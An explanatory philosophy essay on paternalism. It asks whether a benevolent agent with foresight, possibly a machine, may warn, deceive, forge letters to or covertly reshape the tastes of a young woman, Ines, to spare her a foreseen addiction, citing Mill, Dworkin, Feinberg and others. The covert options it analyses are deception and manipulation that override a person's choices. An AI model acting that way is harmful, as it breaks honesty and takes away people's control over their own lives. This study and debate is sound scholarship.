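# Should a powerful agent steer a person's life to prevent harm it foresees?

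## What exactly is the question?

Paternalism is interference with a person's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, for their own good. Standard examples are seat-belt laws and a doctor hiding a grim diagnosis from a patient. Philosophers in the liberal tradition have debated paternalism since John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), usually focusing on the state and on single acts, such as taking a drug or riding without a helmet. The question becomes harder when it concerns a whole life. May a powerful, well-meaning agent that can see where a person's life is heading steer that life away from harm without asking? The agent may be a parent, a state, a god or a machine. In *Brave New World*, Sunstein (2025) considers AI "choice engines" that would make up for consumers' poor information and biases.

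Take one case. Ines is 22. She has applied for a job in a distant city and will move there as soon as the offer arrives. The agent foresees that she will fall into an addiction in that city and that it will last ten years. It also foresees that she will meet her closest friend there, and find the work that she later values most. Ines knows none of this. The agent could do any of the following:

1. Warn her, and leave the decision with her.
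2. Arrange for a rival offer, from an employer near home, to reach her first.
3. Keep the city offer from her, so that she supposes the employer never wrote.
4. Forge a rejection in the employer's name.
5. Begin years earlier and shape her tastes, so that she never wants to go.

Only the warning gives Ines a chance of keeping the friend and the work while avoiding the addiction, since she could still go to the city and be careful. The other four work by keeping her out of the city, so if they succeed, she loses the friend and the work too.

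The list runs roughly from the option that leaves Ines the most control to the one that leaves her the least. LSE's *Identity Threat* describes a similar range: Tina, who is the better judge of universities, has several plans for steering Ursula toward one called Cachet, and Ursula has more reason to resent some plans than others. Cholbi, in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, proposes ranking such acts by the rational powers they intrude on. He names these powers recognition, discrimination and satisfaction, which are roughly seeing what is worth wanting, choosing among such things, and getting what one has chosen. A forged rejection frustrates Ines's wants without changing them, while shaping her tastes changes the wants themselves. The order is still open to dispute, because the forged rejection would hurt Ines and shaping her tastes never would.

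### Power, goodwill and foresight

The case idealises the agent in three ways. The agent has the *power* to carry out any of the five options competently. It has *goodwill* and wants nothing for itself. It also has *foresight*, meaning that it knows how Ines's life will go if it does nothing and under each intervention. Knowing the results of each intervention is the more demanding requirement. An agent might know that the city leads to addiction without knowing what staying at home leads to.

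These generous assumptions remove the easy objections. Grill (2012), in *Paternalism*, thinks the most promising case against paternalism combines our reasons for not interfering with pessimism about how selfish, corrupt and incompetent people are when they try to benefit others. If we stipulate that the agent is neither selfish nor incompetent, we can see which objections are left. Sunstein makes a related point in the abstract of The Living Library's *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, which says that a norm against manipulation generally works well but can lead to serious errors when the manipulator is informed and really cares about the chooser's welfare. No parent or government fits that description for long, so later sections relax all three assumptions, especially foresight, because a wrong forecast is the one fault that power and goodwill make worse.

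### Dworkin's three conditions

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin proposes that X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing Z, or by omitting it, when three things hold:

1. Z interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy.
2. X acts without Y's consent.
3. X acts only because X believes that Z will improve Y's welfare (or stop it from declining), or otherwise serve Y's interests, values or good.

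Dworkin calls the interference condition the trickiest, and Ines's case shows why. A forged rejection is a lie, which he counts as a clear case of interference. A warning does not interfere with her, just as the label on a cigarette packet does not interfere with a smoker. The withheld offer is harder to classify, because Dworkin counts withholding information as interference only where the person has a right to have it. If the agent takes the letter out of her post, it interferes. If it persuades the employer not to write, Ines loses nothing she had a claim to, although the two cases look the same to her. Dworkin has a similar puzzle about a father who distrusts one child with money and leaves that child's share to another, with instructions to spend it in the first child's interest. The first child had no legal claim to the inheritance, so it is hard to say what the father has interfered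 with.

Grill defines interference either as restriction of choice, where the agent removes options, or as substitution of judgment, where the agent decides in the person's place. Shaping Ines's tastes doesn't restrict her choice, since the city is always open to her and she just never wants it, but it substitutes the agent's judgment for hers about as thoroughly as anything could. Both definitions presuppose some area in which a person's own say should be decisive, and Grill regards the borders of that area as a largely unsolved puzzle. The person's age also matters, because an agent that shapes tastes over years would probably have to start with a child, and most people regard shaping a child's tastes as part of upbringing. Mill put the burden of proof on those who object to paternalism toward children, but on those who practise it toward adults of sound mind.

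Dworkin's consent condition requires only that the agent act *without* the person's consent, which is weaker than acting *against* a refusal. A person who doesn't know what is happening neither agrees nor refuses, so all the covert options meet the condition. The report returns later to whether an earlier or imagined agreement could stand in for real consent.

The third condition concerns motive, and a real case shows what hangs on it. In 2014 the Canadian clarinettist Eric Abramovitz won a place to study with Yehuda Gilad at the Colburn Conservatory in Los Angeles, where only two such places open each year. According to WLRN's *Musician Wins $260,000 In Lawsuit Against Ex-Girlfriend Who Sabotaged Career* (2018), his girlfriend got to the acceptance email first. She declined in his name, deleted the message and wrote to him as Gilad from an address she had set up, turning him down and offering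 a place elsewhere that she knew he could not afford. An Ontario judge awarded Abramovitz 350,000 Canadian dollars, of which 25,000 was for the loss of "a closely held personal dream". (She did not defend the suit.)

The girlfriend withheld an offer, forged a rejection and made a sham rival offer. These acts meet Dworkin's first two conditions but fail the last because, according to the judge's finding quoted in Classic FM's *Girlfriend sued for $375,000 after impersonating clarinetist and sabotaging his career*, she apparently acted to keep him in Montreal and in the relationship. If a benevolent agent had done the same things, they would be paternalism, but he would still have lost the scholarship and the months of study.

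Motives are seldom so clear. A mother who forged the letter might want Ines safe and also want her nearby. Dworkin himself wonders whether "only" is too strong, and Grill mentions that the condition could apply by degrees, so that an act is paternalistic to the extent that benevolence explains it. That complication doesn't arise in Ines's case because we assume the agent means well. But the agent could still be wrong about what is good for Ines, and it would still be acting paternalistically, since on most definitions, as Grill notes, believing that the interference will help is enough.

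### Soft and hard, means and ends

*Soft* paternalism interferes only with choices that are uninformed or not voluntary. *Hard* paternalism also interferes with informed, voluntary choices. (Economists often use "soft" differently, to mean any mild interference.) Mill's example is a man about to step onto a damaged bridge. If he can't be warned, a soft paternalist will hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows of the danger. If he knows and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist will let him, but a hard paternalist may still stop him.

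Soft paternalism supports warning Ines, but probably nothing further down the list. She resembles the man on the bridge, except that the agent can talk to her, while Mill's bystander cannot talk to the stranger. If she hears the warning, believes it and decides to go anyway, anything the agent then does to stop her is hard paternalism. If she does not believe it, which seems more likely at 22, it is unclear whether her choice is informed. Grill observes that the standard for a voluntary choice may rise with the stakes, perhaps so far that nobody could ever be sure a person had met it. He also warns against calling a choice involuntary merely because its results are bad, since the observer then imposes a private standard of reasonableness. An agent with foresight will find this mistake hard to avoid, because everyone is ignorant compared with it. But people never know the full consequences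 of their choices, so that ignorance alone cannot make a choice involuntary.

Paternalism can help people reach ends they already have (*means* paternalism) or replace those ends with better ones (*ends* paternalism). Dworkin calls these weak and strong paternalism, and gives the example of a man jumping out of a window. A means paternalist may stop him if he mistakenly thinks he will float down. If he jumps because he thinks it is important to be spontaneous, only an ends paternalist may stop him.

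Keeping Ines out of the city would be means paternalism if addiction were all that awaited her there, since avoiding it is presumably one of her ends already. But somebody has to weigh ten bad years against the friend and the work, and her present ends may not settle the matter, since she has never met the friend and does not yet care about the work. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) examines choices like this, which change the values by which the person will later judge them. For example, someone who prefers a child-free life adopts a child and comes to prefer being a parent, and emigrants tend to take on some of the values of the country they move to. We therefore need to specify when Ines holds "the ends she already has". The case of shaped tastes is clearer, because the agent sets out to give Ines different ends, and that is ends paternalism however good the new ones are.

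### Nudges, coercion, deception and manipulation

A *nudge* is a change in how a choice is presented that predictably shifts what people choose, without removing options or making any of them much harder or more expensive to choose. The term comes from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. The Cato Institute's *Market Test or Government Guess* quotes their 2008 requirement that a nudge be "easy and cheap to avoid." Putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria counts as a nudge, but banning junk food does not. Thaler and Sunstein also say the person nudged should judge whether she is better off, though this test has its own problems.

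*Coercion* makes an option worse for the person who takes it, typically by a threat. *Deception*, as Dworkin points out, can make an option harder to take without making it worse, and it hides the difficulty from the person. A working definition of *manipulation* is influence that is neither force nor honest persuasion. Philosophers disagree about most other aspects of manipulation, and Cohen (2025) remarks in *An Elusive Concept* that the notion is still not well understood.

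| Option | Can Ines still take the city job? | What she believes | Kind of influence | Paternalism on Dworkin's test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Yes | The truth, if she accepts it | Honest persuasion | Normally not |
| Rival offer first | Yes, if both offers stay open | Nothing false about either job | A nudge, or something more | Doubtful |
| Offer withheld | Only if she contacts the employer | That no offer came | Deception by silence | Yes, if she had a right to the letter |
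| Rejection forged | Only if she finds out | That the employer refused her | Deception by a lie | Yes |
| Tastes shaped | Yes, but she never wants it | Perhaps nothing false | Manipulation | Yes, if substituting judgment is interference |

Everything below the warning counts as manipulation under the working definition. Coercion does not appear because an agent this powerful does not need to threaten anyone.

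Even a warning may be paternalistic. Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that giving someone reasons can be paternalistic when it comes from distrust of her ability to weigh them, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on what is hers to decide. Bondy (2024) disputes this and holds that rational persuasion, if it is paternalistic at all, interferes with a person's inquiry. On Tsai's terms, one frank conversation with Ines would hardly count as paternalistic, but a warning every morning for a month might.

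The rival offer is the hardest of the five to classify. Pettigrew cites experiments by the psychologists Dana Carney and Mahzarin Banaji, in which people preferred to buy from the first salesperson they met and were more likely to choose the first of two products shown in quick succession. A cafeteria can use the same effect by listing healthy dishes at the top of the menu. If both offers would have reached Ines anyway and the agent only swaps their order, it nudges her. If it creates the second job or raises the salary, it changes her incentives, so the act falls outside Thaler and Sunstein's definition of a nudge, although few people would object to an extra job offer. If the rival employer wants a signature by Friday and the agent has timed the other letter for Monday, Ines never gets to compare the two, which is close to withholding an offer from her.

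### From one lunch to a whole life

The cafeteria changes one lunch. A customer who wants crisps can see them, reach a little lower for them, and choose again tomorrow. Moving to a new city for a job may be a different kind of decision. Ullmann-Margalit (1985), in *Opting*, gave four features of "big" personal decisions: they transform the person's core beliefs and desires; they cannot be reversed; the person knows both of these things when deciding; and the option she rejected remains part of how she tells the story of her life. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *The Psychology of Life's Most Important Decisions*, the researcher Shahar Hechtlinger says that decisions such as moving to another country or making a big career change can alter what it is like to be a person, most likely for both better and worse.

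Ullmann-Margalit leaves out turning points that happen to people, such as an accident or a death in the family. Withholding an offer turns a decision into an event of that kind, except that Ines doesn't know anything has happened. She has no rejected option to look back on. A forged rejection does leave her with a lost option to think about, but she will wrongly remember that she was turned down in that city.

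Ullmann-Margalit calls it *drifting* when someone takes a series of small steps and sees only in retrospect that they settled the shape of her life, and she suggests drug addiction as an example. Ines would choose the city, but she would drift into the addiction rather than decide on it. If the agent shaped her tastes, it would make her drift too, in the direction it prefers. It could do this with a remark here and a book there, each small enough to pass for a nudge. Ines could not easily avoid the series as a whole, because she would have to notice it first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) contrasts ordinary tactics such as the guilt trip with the extreme case of global manipulation, the reprogramming of all or most of a person's mental states. Giving Ines a distaste for one city falls well short of that, as does giving her a settled preference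 for staying near home, though the preference comes closer because it bears on whom she meets and what work she looks for.

The influence is also harder to undo. Ullmann-Margalit advises breaking big decisions, where possible, into smaller, reversible steps, such as teaching for a term in a foreign country before accepting a chair there. An agent that had warned Ines could suggest a short trial in the city, but if it had deceived her, the suggestion would expose the deception. Abramovitz learned the truth only because he auditioned for Gilad again, for a different programme, and Gilad asked why Abramovitz had turned him down. He eventually studied with Gilad and went on to the Toronto Symphony. Ines has no particular reason to write again to an employer that refused her, and if the agent has shaped her tastes, she will not want anything undone.

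Foresight also lets an agent produce a much larger effect than usual with a small act. A cafeteria manager who moves the fruit might sell a few more apples. An agent that can foresee the consequences could redirect forty years of Ines's life by swapping the order of two emails. If both offers stayed open, the swap would still meet the definition of a nudge.

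## Why might intervening be right, and does it insult the person?

If swapping two emails would spare Ines ten years of addiction, the agent needs a reason to leave them alone. The case for intervening has four premises:

1. Ines will suffer a grave harm if the agent does nothing.
2. The agent can prevent the harm at little cost.
3. Anyone who can prevent a grave harm at little cost ought to do so.
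4. Nothing in Ines's case outweighs that duty.

If all four are true, the agent ought to intervene. Foresight and power seem to guarantee the first two, and few people reject the third outright, so most of the philosophical dispute is about the fourth.

### The duty to rescue

Philosophers call the third premise the duty of easy rescue. In the best-known example, which Peter Singer gave in 1972, someone walking past a shallow pond sees a child drowning and ought to wade in, even though their clothes will get muddy. Mill, who is usually cited against paternalism, also thinks that people owe one another help. In *On Liberty* he denies that his doctrine is one of "selfish indifference", and his list of wrongs against others includes "selfish abstinence from defending them against injury". (He may have had in mind injuries that other people inflict, which would weaken the comparison with Ines.)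 In the same sentence he condemns "falsehood or duplicity in dealing with them". An agent that watched Ines pack and said nothing would come close to the wrong of abstaining, and one that forged a rejection would commit the wrong of duplicity, but an agent could avoid both by warning her.

Singer's child wants to get out of the water and loses nothing by the rescue. The rescuer loses only a pair of trousers and does not have to deceive anyone. When the agent keeps Ines out of the city, Ines bears most of the loss. She loses the friend and the work, and in most versions she ends up with a false belief about her own life. So the second premise is safe only if "little cost" means little cost to the agent. If Ines's losses count too, somebody has to weigh the addiction against everything that comes with it, and the result may not be clear.

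The duty also doesn't specify the means. If a warning would save Ines, the agent does its duty by warning her and has no reason to forge anything. The argument therefore applies to the covert options only if the agent foresees that Ines would listen to a plain warning and go anyway, which is the case worth debating.

### The bridge and the perfect manipulator

In *On Liberty*, Mill says a bystander may seize a man about to cross an unsafe bridge and turn him back. This does not really infringe the man's liberty, since "he does not desire to fall into the river". But Mill sets two conditions that later versions of the example tend to drop. There must be "no time to warn him", and the harm must be certain. Where there is only a danger, Mill thinks only the man himself can judge whether his motive for crossing is good enough, and others may only warn him, unless he is a child, delirious, or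 too excited or absorbed to think.

Foresight would greatly widen this exception. People are seldom certain that a choice will end in harm, so Mill's exception covers little beyond cases like the unsafe bridge. An agent with foresight would have that certainty far more often and could apply the exception to every bad marriage and failed business it foresees. The exception would also cover Ines, who does not want to become addicted any more than the man wants to fall into the river.

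But the agent can warn Ines, and she gains a friend and a vocation from the city, whereas the man gains nothing from falling into the river. Even if the harm is certain, it still has to be weighed against those gains. Mill lets people run risks because only they can judge whether their motive is sufficient, and someone still has to make that judgment when the harm is known exactly.

Addiction gives the intervener another argument. Mill would not enforce a contract by which a person sells himself into slavery, because he would be giving up all his future freedom, and that freedom was the reason for leaving him alone. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dworkin extends this reasoning to drugs that destroy the mind, since restricting someone's autonomy now may preserve more of it later. Ten years of addiction would take away much of Ines's power to run her own life, so respect for autonomy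 does not obviously favour leaving her alone. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Ines recovers, unlike the slave, and because the agent would be preventing a move to another city, which does not itself destroy her mind.

Sunstein's *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015) presents the purest case for intervening. It imagines a "benign, all-knowing, welfare-promoting manipulator", a sort of ideal parent who never makes mistakes. A welfarist, who judges acts only by how well people's lives go, should celebrate such a manipulator. Sunstein adds that people who find out they were manipulated and hate it suffer a loss, which the welfarist must also count. Secrecy prevents that loss only for as long as the secret lasts.

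He also thinks that real manipulators are rarely benign or well informed, and he asks why they don't try persuasion if they care about the chooser. They may have a good answer, for instance that there is no time or that the chooser is a child or very ill. He sees considerable merit in graphic warnings on cigarette packets, assuming they save lives that a plain statement of the facts would not. Ines's agent could give a similar answer, since it has looked ahead and seen persuasion fail.

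In *Evaluating Manipulation*, Sunstein (2025) gives two separate grounds for thinking manipulation wrong. The welfarist ground is that it replaces the choices of people who probably know their own situation with the choices of outsiders who probably don't. The Kantian ground is that it deprives people of agency and insults their dignity. Sunstein objects, for example, that someone who studied psychology in order to get friends to do things would be treating them as instruments. If an agent can foresee the harm, the welfarist ground no longer applies, but the Kantian one still does.

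The strictest Kantians prohibit all lying and force. As Dworkin points out, they reject these even as ways to stop one person from harming another, so they would also reject them as ways to stop Ines from harming herself. Most people are less strict and would lie to a murderer about where his victim is hiding, so they need some other reason for refusing to lie to Ines for her own sake.

### Can an agent that foresees everything be neutral?

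Defenders of nudging have an argument that seems to make the fourth premise easier to accept. Whoever runs a cafeteria has to put the food in some order, and every order makes customers take more of some dishes and less of others. Lichtenberg (2016), in *For Your Own Good*, concludes that nudging is permissible because it is inevitable, and nobody can have a duty to avoid what they cannot avoid. A retirement plan likewise has to have some rule for employees who do nothing. In one plan that she cites, the share of employees saving rose from 49 to 86 per cent when enrolment became automatic.

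Lichtenberg thinks that even giving information involves nudging, and she retells a case from the lawyer William Simon. Early in his career, Simon defended Mrs. Jones, whom the police had charged with leaving the scene of a minor traffic accident and who had to decide whether to accept a plea deal. Simon insisted that the decision was hers, went through the pros and then the cons, and finished by saying that if she took the deal "it wouldn't be total justice". She was ready to refuse it. A more experienced colleague then went over the same considerations, but he put the disadvantages of a trial last and left out Simon's closing remark, and she took the deal.

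Unlike Simon, who did not know what his last sentence would do, the agent knows what every sentence would do. Suppose that of a hundred honest ways to warn Ines, three would persuade her to stay. By choosing a wording, the agent in effect decides whether she stays or goes. Drawing a wording at random does not avoid this, because the agent foresees the draw as well. So an agent like this cannot be neutral in its effects. This does not settle whether it may aim at the effects it prefers.

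The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch object that someone who intentionally shapes a choice imposes one will on another, which accidental influences don't do. Lichtenberg replies that "imposing" is a loaded word for a nudge, because it suggests that the person cannot escape. Even if the influence is bad in some way, its benefits may outweigh that, and a government that refuses to nudge leaves nudging to companies such as PepsiCo, which want soft drinks at the front of the vending machine for their own reasons.

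She also thinks that some deliberate influence isn't bad at all. In a three-month trial, suppliers to the US government who signed a rebate form at the top instead of the bottom admitted to owing an extra $1.59 million. (Researchers have since failed to reproduce the laboratory finding behind such forms, but the moral point does not depend on whether they work.)

Lichtenberg was writing about cafeterias and pension forms, and her first reply no longer works when the nudger has foresight. Customers can resist a nudge, and some do. An agent that foresees exactly how Ines will respond can use only nudges she won't resist. She would still be free to choose the city, in that nothing would stop her, but there would be no chance of her choosing it.

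It is harder to say what intention adds. Dworkin asks whether customers choose more autonomously when the manager puts the food out at random than when the manager produces the same arrangement on purpose. They see the same trays and take the same lunch either way, so it is hard to find a difference in their choices. If there is a difference, it seems to lie in what the manager has done to them. Similarly, Ines might read the same two emails in the same order whether or not anyone had arranged it, but somebody else has intervened in her decision only if the order was arranged.

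Mill faced a similar problem with taxes on alcohol, and his solution in *On Liberty* is more useful here than either side of the modern debate. He argues that a tax meant only to make alcohol harder to get differs from a ban only in degree, so it is justified only if a ban would be. But the state has to raise revenue, much of it from taxes on goods, and any such tax will put something out of somebody's reach. The state should therefore tax the goods people can best spare, above all those it thinks harmful in excess. It may tax these up to the rate that raises the most money, provided it needs the money. Mill thus allows the state to direct influence it must exert anyway, but not to increase that influence in order to steer people.

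Under this rule, a parent forwarding both letters to Ines may put the one from the nearby employer on top, since one has to be. Nobody has to withhold a letter, forge one or create a rival job.

Influence is also easier to avoid than the cafeteria example suggests. Lichtenberg cites an online experiment on organ donation by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein. When participants had to opt in, 42 per cent agreed to donate, and when they had to opt out, 82 per cent remained donors. When they had to answer with no default, 79 per cent chose to donate. The parent could likewise hand Ines both letters at once and ask what she thinks.

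Mill's rule suits parents and states because they have other business with the person, such as post to forward or revenue to raise. The idealised agent has no such business, because it wants nothing for itself. It would make nearly every change to Ines's circumstances for the sake of the result, so the rule would permit very few such changes. The agent still has to choose between acting and leaving her alone. If it leaves her alone, it knows she will become addicted, but it does not aim at that. If leaving her alone is wrong, the reason is the duty to rescue, and the argument that nobody can be neutral adds nothing to that reason.

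### What is left of Mill's case against paternalism

Some of Mill's reasons for leaving adults alone depend on outsiders knowing less than the person does. In *On Liberty*, he writes that people care more about their own well-being than almost anyone else does, and that even the most ordinary person knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than an outsider can. Outsiders have to rely on general presumptions, which may be false, or true but misapplied to the individual. The argument Mill calls the strongest of all also depends on outsiders' limited knowledge. When the public interferes in purely personal conduct, he writes, "the odds are that it interferes wrongly, and in the wrong place".

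Critics have doubted these claims even for ordinary cases. Lichtenberg says Mill overlooks mothers, who may care about a person's welfare as much as the person does. She adds that self-deception and overconfidence often keep people from seeing what is good for them. Grill traces the modern debate to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who argued that Mill was too optimistic about people's judgment of their own interests. Hart pointed to passing desires, inner compulsions, inattention to consequences and subtle manipulation by others.

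These reasons disappear if we assume the agent has foresight and goodwill. An agent that knows how Ines will feel in each year of each possible life doesn't need general presumptions. Dworkin observes that if nobody can tell beneficial interference from the harmful kind, a flat ban may do more good overall than judging case by case. This fallback argument fails too, because an agent with foresight can tell them apart. We would need evidence to know how close any real agent comes to this, and Mill's argument gets stronger as the forecasts get worse.

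Mill makes a different argument in the chapter on individuality in *On Liberty*. He writes that perception, judgment and even moral preference "are exercised only in making a choice", and that like muscles they improve only with use. A person who lets the world choose his plan of life "might be guided in some good path, and kept out of harm's way", but Mill asks what will be "his comparative worth as a human being". This is very nearly Ines's case, and Mill objects even though he grants that the guide is right and the person comes to no harm.

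Part of the objection is that people get better at choosing by practising, so those who never choose stay bad at it. The agent could check whether this is true of Ines. Withholding one letter would leave her plenty of other decisions to practise on, and ten years of addiction might leave her fewer, so the need for practice could even favour intervening. The objection becomes stronger as the agent steers more. Mill says that people exercise the faculties used in choosing in proportion to how much of their conduct they decide for themselves. If an agent settled every large question in Ines's life, she would have only small decisions to practise on.

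The other part, which doesn't depend on training, is that a person's way of arranging his life is best, in a line that Dworkin quotes, "because it is his own mode". Suppose a grandmaster watching two beginners play reaches over and moves a queen out of danger. The move is better than the one the beginner would have made, but it spoils the game, and neither the grandmaster's skill nor perfect foresight about how the game would end changes that.

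This argument still holds under the stipulation, but it doesn't tell us how much choosing for oneself is worth. Mill claims that the evil of letting others constrain a person for his own good far outweighs all the errors he is likely to commit against advice. Nobody who judges by consequences could know that in advance about every case, and Lichtenberg suspects that Mill, though he called himself a utilitarian, valued freedom without qualification. If deciding for oneself is instead one part of a good life among others, the agent can include it in the forecast, and ten years of addiction might well outweigh one lost decision. The right to choose can therefore rule out intervention in every case only if it is something other than a large benefit.

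### Sovereignty, substitution and insult

In *Harm to Self* (1986), Joel Feinberg proposes a right of that kind. He compares an adult to a sovereign state, which has authority over its territory whether or not it governs well. A better-run neighbour violates that authority if it sends in engineers uninvited, even to improve the harvest. Adults likewise have *personal sovereignty* over decisions that mainly concern themselves. This right doesn't derive from the person's good, so they keep it even when they use it badly. On this view, an agent that overrides such a decision wrongs the person just as much when its judgment is better than theirs.

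Grill states the idea more exactly in *Anti-paternalism and Invalidation of Reasons*. On his analysis, Feinberg blocks reasons of personal good from supporting acts that limit liberty, rather than weighing a person's good against her liberty and finding liberty heavier. If Feinberg is right, the agent may not count Ines's addiction in favour of such an act at all, however long the addiction will last and however certain it is. This makes the right very secure, but it also creates hard cases, because neither doubling the years of addiction nor halving the interference would change anything. Grill reports that philosophers such as Richard Arneson and Peter de Marneffe find this kind of resistance extreme.

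Two limits make Feinberg's own position less extreme. According to *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* (Arneson, 2005), he allows a government to tax cigarettes partly to discourage smoking, which is a paternalistic aim. He also protects only choices that are voluntary enough, which leaves him with the soft paternalist's difficulty. Sovereignty protects Ines's choice if she believes the warning and goes anyway, but it is unclear whether it protects her choice if she doesn't believe it.

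According to Seana Shiffrin, a paternalist wrongs another person by substituting her own judgment or agency for theirs, because she thinks hers is better, in a matter that is properly theirs to control. LSE's example of Tina and Ursula applies this idea to superior judgment. Ursula may well admit that Tina is the better judge of universities, but she is unlikely to admit that Tina is her moral superior, entitled to guide choices that mainly concern Ursula. Proof that Tina was right would not answer Ursula's complaint, which is that Tina had no right to guide the choice.

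Of the theories considered here, Shiffrin's best explains why the options feel so different. A warning offers Ines the agent's judgment and leaves hers in place. A forged letter replaces her judgment with the agent's, and so does a lifetime of shaping her tastes. The bystander at the bridge briefly overrides the man's decision, but does so in line with what the man wants, since he has no wish to fall. Shiffrin's theory is less helpful for judging how serious the wrong is. Ursula has grounds for resentment, and people can resent an act that they are also glad of. Many people would choose a justified grievance over ten years of addiction.

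In *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), Jonathan Quong defines paternalism as trying to promote someone's good out of a judgment that she would not manage the matter well herself, even with the relevant information. He thinks acting on this judgment wrongs her because it denies her standing as a free and equal citizen, who is supposed to be capable of forming and pursuing a plan of life.

If the agent's judgment really is better, it probably does not wrong Ines in this way. The agent would be acting on a true and well-supported belief about her, and it is hard to see how the content of such a belief could itself wrong her. Teachers act on beliefs of that sort every day. The agent's claim to know better is also less insulting than a neighbour's would be. A neighbour who proposes to run Ines's life ranks himself above an equal, but an agent that can see the future has the same advantage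 over everyone, so it does not rank her below any of her peers. Quong could answer that the wrong lies in acting on the belief, and that the agent still treats her as less than a full chooser, which would bring his view close to Shiffrin's.

His condition about information causes the agent more trouble. The agent cannot appeal to Ines's ignorance, because it could tell her what it knows. It has to suppose that she would choose badly even then. She would probably ignore the warning, but that would show good judgment, because sensible people don't give up jobs when a stranger claims to know the next ten years of their lives. The agent lacks credentials, which it could easily earn with its foresight, say by telling her on Monday what will be in the newspaper for the rest of the week. If she then believed the warning and still went, the agent might have reason to think poorly of her judgment,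 but her choice would be informed.

Other philosophers have attacked Quong's account more directly. Volberg (2015), in *Implications of Paternalism and Buck-passing*, argues that it makes impossible demands, given that paternalism is a prima facie wrong and people have a duty to reduce the amount of wrong in the world. Fox (2019), in *What's Special about the Insult of Paternalism?*, denies that paternalism involves any special insult. In Fox's view, it is just one way of failing to show recognition respect, the respect owed to someone simply as a person, whatever their abilities. Fox thinks the search for a unique insult has misled theorists so far that some no longer require a paternalist to act for the other person's sake.

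Sládeček (2024), in *What is wrong with anti-paternalism?*, defends two arguments that Quong had dismissed. Sládeček limits the claim that people judge best for themselves to particular situations in which their own judgment should be decisive. Sládeček also keeps the appeal to autonomy, but allows weak interventions within strict limits. This version of the autonomy argument might therefore allow the agent to swap the emails but not to forge a letter.

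### The defenders of paternalism

In *Against Autonomy*, Conly rejects the idea that autonomy is inviolable. She argues that people reason so badly that their choices often defeat their own goals, and a government would often serve those goals better by preventing people from acting on their decisions. Lichtenberg quotes her as saying that autonomy "is not all that valuable". Conly answers the charge of insult by pointing out that everyone, including legislators, has these weaknesses, so a law that guards against them doesn't treat anyone as inferior.

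Conly thinks the state should interfere only when the conduct really conflicts with people's long-term ends, the measure works, its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and no more efficient measure would achieve the same result. She counts people's dislike of being told what to do among the drawbacks. Her main examples are bans on trans fats and cigarette sales, and limits on portion sizes. Lichtenberg notes that these laws restrain sellers rather than the people they protect, which may be why they seem less objectionable.

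Conly's argument only partly fits Ines's case. Conly defends public laws, which people can read, criticise and repeal, while the agent would be acting in secret on one person. She also supports intervening only to help people achieve ends they already have, and it is uncertain whether staying at home would serve Ines's. Finally, her evidence concerns common mistakes, such as underrating a familiar risk, whereas Ines lacks information that no human has.

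The philosopher Jason Hanna defends a more general principle, which he calls *pro-paternalism*. He holds that serving a person's interests always counts in favour of an intervention, and that people may intervene when doing so best serves the person and wrongs nobody else. Feinberg rejects the person's own interests as a reason to intervene. Lichtenberg, who is mainly defending nudges, similarly asks Mill's followers why a person's own good should never be enough to justify imposing on them, when nearly everyone accepts that protecting third parties sometimes is. Feinberg's answer is that harm to third parties crosses a border and harm to oneself does not, but this will satisfy only those who already accept that there is such a border.

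Hanna distinguishes three versions of the insult objection, which place the insult in the paternalist's motive, in the message the act expresses, or in the status the paternalist claims. Quong's difficulties with true beliefs belong to the motive version. On the message version, the wrong consists in telling Ines that she can't run her own life. Secrecy would then make steering her better, because an agent that is never found out tells her nothing. This is a strange result, since most people think secrecy makes steering worse.

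The remaining objection, which Ursula also raises, is that an agent that steers someone's life claims a higher status than that person. A defender of paternalism can reply that nobody claims a higher status by pulling a stranger out of the path of a bus. But showing the same of an agent that decides where Ines will live would take a different argument, because the stranger doesn't want to be hit and the rescuer substitutes his own judgment for the stranger's only for a second.

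The choice of means is a problem for Hanna too. Dworkin finds it very implausible that an act's permissibility could depend only on whether it benefits the person and harms no one else, because that ignores how the benefit comes about. Most people would see a large moral difference between forging a letter and swapping two emails, even if both had equally good results for Ines.

These philosophers disagree less in practice than their principles suggest. Each has reason to prefer a warning to a forged letter if the warning would work, and an agent with foresight can make its warnings very convincing. They would still disagree about whether to stop Ines if she saw the proof, believed that she faced ten years of addiction, and bought the ticket anyway. Feinberg would let her go. Shiffrin's account implies that stopping her would wrong her, though perhaps preventing a grave enough harm could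 justify the wrong. Conly might stop her if going to the city would defeat her own long-term ends, and Hanna might do so if Ines would be better off at home. A better forecast would not resolve the disagreement between Feinberg and Hanna, because they could agree about everything that would happen to Ines and still disagree about whether to stop her.

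## When does steering someone for their own good count as manipulation?

The usual objection to a benevolent agent that steers people covertly is that it manipulates them. If manipulation is any influence other than force or honest persuasion, this objection applies to everything the agent could do to Ines except warn her. But it also applies to a job applicant who wears a suit to the interview, since the interviewer learns very little about the applicant from one day's clothes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this example and points out that anyone who defines manipulation this broadly, and also thinks it is always wrong, has to condemn every influence except rational persuasion. Philosophers have proposed narrower definitions, which lead to different conclusions about Ines.

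### Bypassing reason, and Gorin's objections

The most familiar proposal is that a manipulator gets around another person's reason instead of engaging it. Subliminal advertising would be a clear case if it worked as well as people imagine. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, retells another from the philosopher Alfred Mele. A dean wants an academic called Beth to work harder and hires psychologists, who brainwash her into holding a tireless scholar's values. Beth's own reasoning plays no part in the change. Conditioning Ines from childhood to dislike the city would bypass her reasoning in the same way, but more slowly.

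Taken literally, this definition leaves out the forged rejection, which works only because Ines can read a letter and draw the obvious conclusion. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum instead define manipulation as hidden influence, which a person isn't aware of and couldn't easily notice. Their definition covers all the covert options. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects, it leaves out nagging and guilt trips, which are hard for the target to miss.

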